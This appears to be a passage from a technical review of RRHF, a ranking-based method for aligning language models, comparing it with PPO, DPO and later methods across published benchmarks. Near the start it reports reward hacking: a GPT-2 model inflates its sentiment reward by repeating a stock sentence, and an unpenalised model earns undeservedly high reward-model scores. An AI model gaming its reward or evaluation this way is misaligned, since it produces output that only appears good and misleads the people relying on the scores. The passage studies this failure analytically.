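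Adding a KL penalty lowered the online version's mean reward to −0.86, which was still higher than in any run with fixed responses. It's hard to say whether the responses were better too, because the score comes from the same reward model that had given the unpenalised model undeservedly high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that in reinforcement learning, a KL penalty allowed a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. This suggests that the penalty keeps the model from drifting too far but doesn't produce better responses for the same amount of drift.

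#### The same failure with film reviews

In a smaller experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They took the sentiment classifier, starting model and generation settings from an earlier study of PPO and its variant NLPO. The classifier gave the SFT model's continuations an average reward of 0.539 before further training.

| Method | Reward without a KL penalty | Reward with a KL penalty |
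|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.796 | 0.626 |
| NLPO | 0.777 | 0.620 |
| RRHF, model's own responses | 0.799 | – |
| RRHF, plus the original reviews | 0.861 | – |
| RRHF, online | 0.990 | 0.635 |

RRHF again matches PPO when it trains only on the model's own responses, and outperforms it when it can also use text from the dataset. The online version also matches PPO when it includes a KL penalty.

The 0.990 score is another case of exploitation. The online model had learned to write "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone", often twice in a row, after different openings. Perplexity did not reveal this because the stock sentence is fluent. It was 32.08, almost the same as for the other RRHF models and lower than the SFT model's 35.47. Yuan and colleagues found the problem only by reading the output. The stable perplexities in the main experiments are therefore weak evidence that nothing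 similar happened there, though the human comparisons are more reassuring.

### Wombat and the cost of training

Yuan and colleagues also used RRHF to build a general assistant called Wombat, with ChatGPT in place of the reward model. They took 52,000 prompts from Alpaca's training data and collected five responses to each: two from ChatGPT and one each from text-davinci-003 (an older OpenAI model), LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT rated all five. The researchers extracted usable ratings for 46,000 prompts and trained Alpaca on those. Wombat's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes ChatGPT as a proxy for human preferences.

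Yuan and colleagues found that Wombat scored higher than Alpaca but lower than ChatGPT on 80 questions. The questions come from *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS's post introducing a chatbot of the same name. In the original test, LMSYS used GPT-4 to rate the answers, but called the evaluation "non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging code and mathematics. Yuan and colleagues don't name the judge they used.

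The scores need even more caution if the judge was also a language model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, examine several biases of such judges, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own writing. Wombat learned from ChatGPT's responses and ratings, so a judge from the same family might favour its style. Some of Wombat's lead over Alpaca may also come simply from imitating a stronger model.

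The showcase examples are uneven. In one, the model's answer about wombats wrongly places them in New Zealand. In another, the task is to teach a six-year-old to work out 6 + 7 without giving the answer directly, but the third sentence of the reply is "6+7 equals 13."

Wombat took little compute to train. The earlier version of the paper gives a training time of two hours on eight graphics processors, and a later appendix gives four hours. Havrilla and colleagues report that with PPO, generating text during training can take up to ten times as long as the training computation.

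RRHF uses fewer models than PPO, but this may save less memory than expected. In trlX, the model being trained, the value model and the reference model can share their frozen layers instead of being stored as three full copies. Combined with other memory-saving techniques, this cut the memory needed for a 6-billion-parameter model by up to 75%, with little effect on the reward. RRHF is still much simpler to program and has fewer settings to tune, so a tie with PPO is a good result.

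## How does RRHF fare against DPO and other methods in later comparisons?

RRHF has no consistent advantage over DPO in later comparisons, and few researchers have tested it. In the most detailed recent study, a variant of RRHF beat DPO on arithmetic but lost to it on mathematical word problems. The ranking loss added little to accuracy where the researchers isolated it, and most of the gain came from imitating a well-chosen response. Tests of related methods suggest that many of the gaps between them shrink when each method gets the same tuning.

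### Chat benchmarks from 2024 and 2025

When Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO in 2024, they used RRHF and SLiC-HF as baselines. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which one version of GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of another. AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's liking for long answers. These are the results from two of the four training setups:

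| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), setup 1 | Arena-Hard, setup 1 | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), setup 2 | Arena-Hard, setup 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 11.6% | 5.8% | 25.3% | 18.1% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 7.3% | 24.1% | 18.9% |

RRHF did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly worse on Arena-Hard. The two losses differ in length normalisation and margin, so these choices either had little effect here or their effects roughly cancelled out.

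Such benchmarks may not test RRHF's ability to learn from a whole ranking. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), a paper on reward hacking, also used RRHF as a baseline, but with only one preferred and one rejected response per prompt. With two responses, RRHF is a hinge loss on a single pair plus an SFT term. The researchers tried six weights for the SFT term, from 0.01 to 10, including the original weight of 1. For SLiC-HF, they tried the same six weights with each of four margins, for a total of 24 settings. RRHF was therefore tuned less, but it also has fewer hyperparameters.

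*RePO* (2025) compares SLiC-HF with DPO in four setups. DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in three of them, by 5 to 14 points, and SLiC-HF led by 4 points in the fourth. The hinge function, $\max(0, \cdot)$, does not seem to be the cause of SLiC-HF's lower win rates, because the paper's own method also uses it and beat the best baseline by 0.2 to 2.8 points.

However, the SLiC-HF scores in two of the four setups are identical to those of Meng and colleagues on all three measures, so the RePO researchers probably reused them. If they trained or evaluated the DPO models separately, the comparison isn't strictly like for like.

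*ConfPO* (2025) shows how much this can matter. Its Arena-Hard scores for SLiC-HF are identical to those of Meng and colleagues in all four setups, which suggests the models were the same. Yet its AlpacaEval 2 scores are 3.6 to 9.5 points higher, perhaps because the judge or the benchmark software had changed. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between methods, so it isn't fair to compare an RRHF score from one paper with a DPO score from another.

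### Training on problems a model already solves

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, compared RRHF with DPO for training a model on problems it already solves every time. All of its solutions are correct, so checking the answers can't separate them, but they can still differ in quality. For 381 − 706 − 602 + 383, one correct solution opens with a paragraph on the order of operations, while another goes straight to numbered steps. They ranked such solutions, trained a model on the rankings, and measured whether it got better at problems it often failed.

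They scored the eight solutions to each problem in several ways:

- **Self-judge:** the model in training compares every pair of solutions, and a solution's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
- **Strong judge:** a larger model, Qwen3-30B, makes the same comparisons.
- **Low entropy:** the score is 1 divided by the average entropy of the model's predictions over the solution, so solutions the model was sure of score highest.
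- **Random:** each solution gets a random score, as a control.

DPO trained on the best and worst solution to each problem. The RRHF variant, σ-RRHF, used all eight, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}$ and $p_i$ are the SFT loss and the response scores from ordinary RRHF, $\lambda$ is the weight of the ranking loss, and the sum covers every pair in which solution $j$ has a higher quality score than solution $i$. The new factor, $w_{ij}$, is the logistic function of the difference between the two quality scores, so pairs that differ more in quality get more weight.

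With either judge, this factor stays between 0.5 and 0.73, because the scores are shares of comparisons won and can differ by at most 1. Entropy scores can differ by much more. For example, average entropies of 0.1 and 0.2 give scores of 10 and 5, and a factor of 0.99.

#### Results on arithmetic

The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning. In the first, it trained on sums of 6 to 10 numbers with 6 to 10 digits each, using only sums it had solved in all eight attempts. In the second, it trained on easier sums of 3 to 6 numbers with 3 to 6 digits each. The test had 200 other problems, with eight attempts at each.

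| Training | Scorer | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@1 after training on easier sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.63% | 51.50% | 10.63% |
| SFT | – | 19.38% | 55.50% | 14.62% |
| DPO | Self-judge | 13.97% | 52.75% | 13.56% |
| DPO | Low entropy | 16.28% | 58.75% | 13.91% |
| σ-RRHF | Self-judge | 21.16% | 54.75% | 18.75% |
| σ-RRHF | Low entropy | 29.25% | 61.75% | 22.35% |
| σ-RRHF | Strong judge | – | – | 19.69% |

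With the low-entropy scorer, σ-RRHF beat SFT by 10 points and DPO by 13. It also did better with this scorer than with the strong judge, although the scorer uses only the model's own probabilities. Hiss and colleagues suggest that low-entropy solutions may be ones the model can already produce reliably, so training on them reinforces sound behaviour.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because σ-RRHF includes an SFT loss and DPO doesn't. DPO was applied to a model without instruction tuning and never trained it to imitate solutions directly. SFT alone had a higher pass@1 than either version of DPO, so imitation was useful here. Adding the same SFT loss to DPO would have shown whether RRHF's ranking loss is better than DPO's.

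DPO may also have needed more tuning. On the easier sums with the self-judge, its pass@1 was 5.06% at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, half the score of the untrained model. It rose steadily to 13.56% at a $\beta$ of 5, the largest value tested, so a larger value might have done better.

σ-RRHF's 10-point lead over SFT also has two possible explanations. One is the ranking loss. The other is that σ-RRHF imitates only the best-scoring solution, while SFT imitates correct solutions without ranking them. Training with SFT on only the lowest-entropy solution would separate the two, but Hiss and colleagues don't report that test for these problems.

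#### How much does the ranking loss add?

One experiment used harder maths problems, which the model had solved in at most two of eight attempts. DPO learned from pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, while σ-RRHF learned from solutions ranked by the self-judge.

| Training on hard sums | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.50% |
| SFT on all correct solutions | 30.19% | 73.00% |
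| DPO, random pairs | 29.56% | 60.50% |
| DPO, pairs chosen by the self-judge | 34.94% | 62.00% |
| σ-RRHF | 39.75% | 77.50% |
| σ-RRHF without the quality factor | 39.62% | 77.00% |
| σ-RRHF without the hinge | 36.56% | 74.00% |
| σ-RRHF without the SFT loss | 6.69% | 28.00% |

Without the SFT loss, the model did worse than if it had not trained at all. BRIO's developers had found something similar with summaries.

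The collapse shows that the SFT loss is necessary, but not how much the ranking loss adds to it. To measure that, Hiss and colleagues separately varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. At 0, the method is plain SFT on the solution the self-judge ranked highest. The ranking loss raised pass@1 by at most 1.1 points over this baseline, at $\lambda = 0.01$, and pass@8 by at most 1.5 points, at $\lambda = 0.1$. When $\lambda$ was 0.5 or higher, including RRHF's original setting of 1, the ranking loss made the model worse.

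Even the gain of 1.1 points could be due to chance. With 1,600 attempts and an accuracy near 40%, the standard error is at least 1.2 points, and larger if some problems are much harder than others. σ-RRHF beat ordinary SFT by 9.6 points, so choosing which solution to imitate probably accounts for about 8.5 of those points.

Hiss and colleagues conclude that most of RRHF's performance in this setting comes from imitating the best response. The evidence supports this for hard sums ranked by a weak judge but is inconclusive for the low-entropy scorer, which gave the best result on the solved problems. They warn against applying their conclusion to that scorer, and leave open whether a better judge would make the ranking loss more useful. In the original RRHF experiments, which used a trained reward model, the ranking loss accounted for most of the improvement in reward.

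Removing the hinge lowered both measures by 3 points. Without it, the loss keeps pushing apart pairs that are already in the right order. Removing the quality factor changed almost nothing. Hiss and colleagues attribute this to noisy scores, but it is probably also because the factor has a narrow range when the scores come from a judge.

#### Results on word problems

The researchers repeated the comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They trained the model on the 2,302 training problems it had solved in all eight attempts, then tested it on the full test set of 1,319 problems. The table shows pass@1, which was 67.83% before training and 68.10% after SFT.

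| Scorer | DPO | σ-RRHF |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | 75.52% | 70.29% |
| Low entropy | 71.17% | 70.50% |
| Random | 67.74% | 64.57% |
| Self-judge | 69.34% | 55.43% |

DPO led with every scorer, although its lead with the low-entropy scorer is small enough to be due to chance. σ-RRHF was also much more sensitive to bad rankings on this task. The self-judge's rankings lowered σ-RRHF's accuracy by 12 points, but DPO still improved slightly with the same judge.

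On the word problems, the self-judge's rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the strong judge's, so it tended to favour solutions that the larger model ranked lower. On the easier sums, the correlation was +0.15. The low-entropy scores agreed moderately with the strong judge on both tasks, with correlations of +0.44 on sums and +0.56 on word problems.

Hiss and colleagues offer two explanations for DPO's lead. First, DPO's loss uses a reference model to limit how far the model moves, whereas σ-RRHF relies on the SFT loss alone for this. Second, σ-RRHF trains the model to reproduce the whole ranking of eight solutions, while DPO uses only the best and the worst, so a biased judge gives σ-RRHF more wrong comparisons to learn.

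These results suggest that the ranking loss can lower accuracy considerably when the ranking is bad, though it adds little to imitation when the ranking is good. Every solution in the training data was correct, including those the self-judge ranked first, and SFT on correct solutions barely changed accuracy. Imitating one correct solution instead of another therefore seems unlikely to lower accuracy by 12 points. With random scores, σ-RRHF amounts to SFT on an arbitrary correct solution plus a ranking loss on noise, and it scored 3.5 points below SFT. The ranking loss probably caused both drops, even though its weight was only 0.1.

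These results have little bearing on finished chat models yet. When the researchers applied DPO to the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which already scored 84.32% on GSM8K, its scores ranged from 82.13% to 84.95%. The low-entropy scorer produced the lowest result, perhaps because instruction tuning had already made the model's predictions more certain. The researchers didn't test σ-RRHF on this model.

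### Do differences between methods survive equal tuning?

Most published comparisons come from researchers introducing their own method, who may give the baselines less attention. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, all starting from the same SFT model and trained on the same preference pairs. The researchers tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method. They excluded RRHF because it learns from lists of responses, but they included SimPO, which scores responses in the same way as RRHF.

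They sort the methods by how the loss treats a pair of responses. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, however large the gap already is. In some of their tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against reference summaries. In others, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered Arena-Hard prompts.

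| Method | Type | Win rate on summaries (3B) | Arena-Hard (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

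On summaries, all the methods except ASFT were nearly tied. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, and the same was true with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The differences among the pairwise methods were small. SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points on the Llama model, but each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the same general instructions, even the two groups did not clearly differ.

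Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap between pointwise and pairwise methods by how each loss uses the model's capacity. Some prompts have higher-scoring responses than others on average. A pointwise loss rewards the model for changing the average score of a prompt's responses, even when they are already in the right order. A pairwise loss doesn't change if both scores rise or fall together, so more of the model's capacity can go to pairs it still ranks wrongly. They expect the difference to matter most when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model, which fits their results.

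RRHF's ranking loss is pairwise in this sense because adding the same amount to every response's score doesn't change the loss. This puts RRHF in the stronger group, though its SFT loss still raises the probability of the best response regardless of the gap in scores.

#### The SFT loss under equal tuning

In this study, including an SFT loss in the preference loss made results worse. ORPO normally includes one, but Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested it without. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SFT first and then used only ORPO's odds-ratio term, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.1%, similar to DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the SFT loss in the second stage reduced the win rate to 13.4%. The original ORPO recipe, which has no separate SFT stage, gave 14.8%.

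Here ORPO matches DPO, whereas in *RePO* it trailed DPO by more than 8 points in three of the four setups. Those weaker scores may have come from how the researchers combined the odds ratio with SFT rather than from the odds ratio itself.

Two differences probably explain the contrast with Hiss and colleagues, whose model collapsed without the SFT loss. First, their model had no SFT stage before it trained on rankings. Second, ORPO's odds-ratio term raises the likelihood of the preferred response by itself and, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, already contains a likelihood term. RRHF's hinge loss does not raise that likelihood once the responses are ranked correctly. It is unclear whether RRHF would do as well as SimPO after a proper SFT stage, with a small SFT loss or none.

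A separate SFT stage doesn't have to use much data. With 5% to 10% of a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, the methods scored at least 95% as high as they did with all of it.

#### A test of unlikelihood on preference pairs

One of the eight methods, ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), is in effect unlikelihood training applied to whole responses. Its loss on a pair, without the separate SFT term, simplifies to

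$$-\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l)$$

where $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the two responses' average token probabilities, as in ORPO. The second term is the unlikelihood penalty, applied to the rejected response's average instead of a single token's probability. If $P_l$ is 0.40, the penalty is 0.51.

This makes the study a better test of unlikelihood on preference data than the baseline in the DPO paper, which minimised $\log p$. Training the 8-billion-parameter model with the loss after SFT raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.7% to 16.4%, but DPO reached 23.4%.

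ASFT's higher scores in the table depend on a change to the loss: Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of each response by a tunable $\beta$. The formula above is the special case where $\beta$ is 1. Tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, which implies the plain unlikelihood loss won about 44% of comparisons, not far above SFT. ORPO gained only 7 points from the same change.

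All these experiments used fixed data. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that methods such as DPO can fail to reach the best model unless the training responses cover whatever any candidate model might write. PPO, which generates its own responses, needs the data to cover only what the best model would write. RRHF with responses collected in advance presumably has the same weakness as DPO, and equal tuning wouldn't remove it.

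### Ranked feedback in 2026

Researchers still work on learning from full rankings, but they now tend to compare their methods with ranked versions of DPO instead of RRHF. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) propose a family of losses called f-RPO. They cite RRHF as an earlier ranked method but don't include it in their experiments.

Their main baselines are PL-DPO and Mallows-RCPO, which combine DPO's reward with statistical models of how people rank things. PL-DPO uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of choosing the first is 0.665 and the chance of then choosing the second is 0.731. Multiplying these gives the ranking a probability of 0.486, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 0.72.

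f-RPO treats each response as a good example when it ranks above others and as a bad example when it ranks below them, with more weight on pairs that are far apart in the ranking. For three responses, the version based on total variation, a measure of how much two distributions differ, has the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\,\sigma(r_1) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{18}\,\sigma(r_2) \;+\; \tfrac{7}{18}\,\sigma(r_3)$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the DPO rewards of the best, middle and worst response. Training pushes the best response up strongly, the middle one up slightly and the worst one down strongly.

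Haldar and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt from models of different strengths and ranked them with a reward model. They trained only on the 1,675 prompts where neighbouring responses differed by at least 0.5 in reward. They then used other prompts to test how well a model's ranking of responses by length-normalised log-probability correlated with the reward model's ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. They also had GPT-4.1 mini compare the trained models' answers with those of the same models before training.

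| Method | Rank correlation, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rank correlation, Qwen2.5-7B | Win rate against the untrained 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.043 | 0.439 | – |
| DPO on pairs | 0.042 | 0.448 | – |
| PL-DPO | 0.047 | 0.453 | 56.5% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 0.039 | 0.467 | 58.8% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.129 | 0.486 | 81.2% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.154 | 0.483 | 70.1% |

f-RPO did best on both measures, but the baselines may not have been at their best. All the methods used the same learning rate, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a single pass through the data. Hiss and colleagues found that DPO on a model without instruction tuning needed a much larger $\beta$, although on a different task. The f-RPO loss in the example is also pointwise, since each term depends on one response's reward. Its lead therefore runs against what Gorbatovski and colleagues found for pairs under equal tuning.

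Unlike the losses of the DPO-based methods, RRHF's loss directly trains the order that the ranking test measures. RRHF would therefore have been a natural baseline here, and it might have done well on this test even if its answers were no better.

The comparison between DPO on pairs and PL-DPO is relevant to RRHF, which also splits each ranking into pairs. Haldar and colleagues argue that splitting discards information. In their results, using the whole ranking raised the correlation by only 0.005 on both models in the table and by 0.014 on a smaller one. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain is about one standard error. Splitting a ranking into pairs seems to lose little when a single reward model supplies all the rankings.

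Ranking more than two responses could matter more when the rankings come from people with different preferences. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying the types of annotators in a dataset requires rankings of at least three responses. RRHF collects such rankings, but its average ranking loss depends only on how often each response beats each of the others, so it can't use the extra information about which annotators agree with each other.
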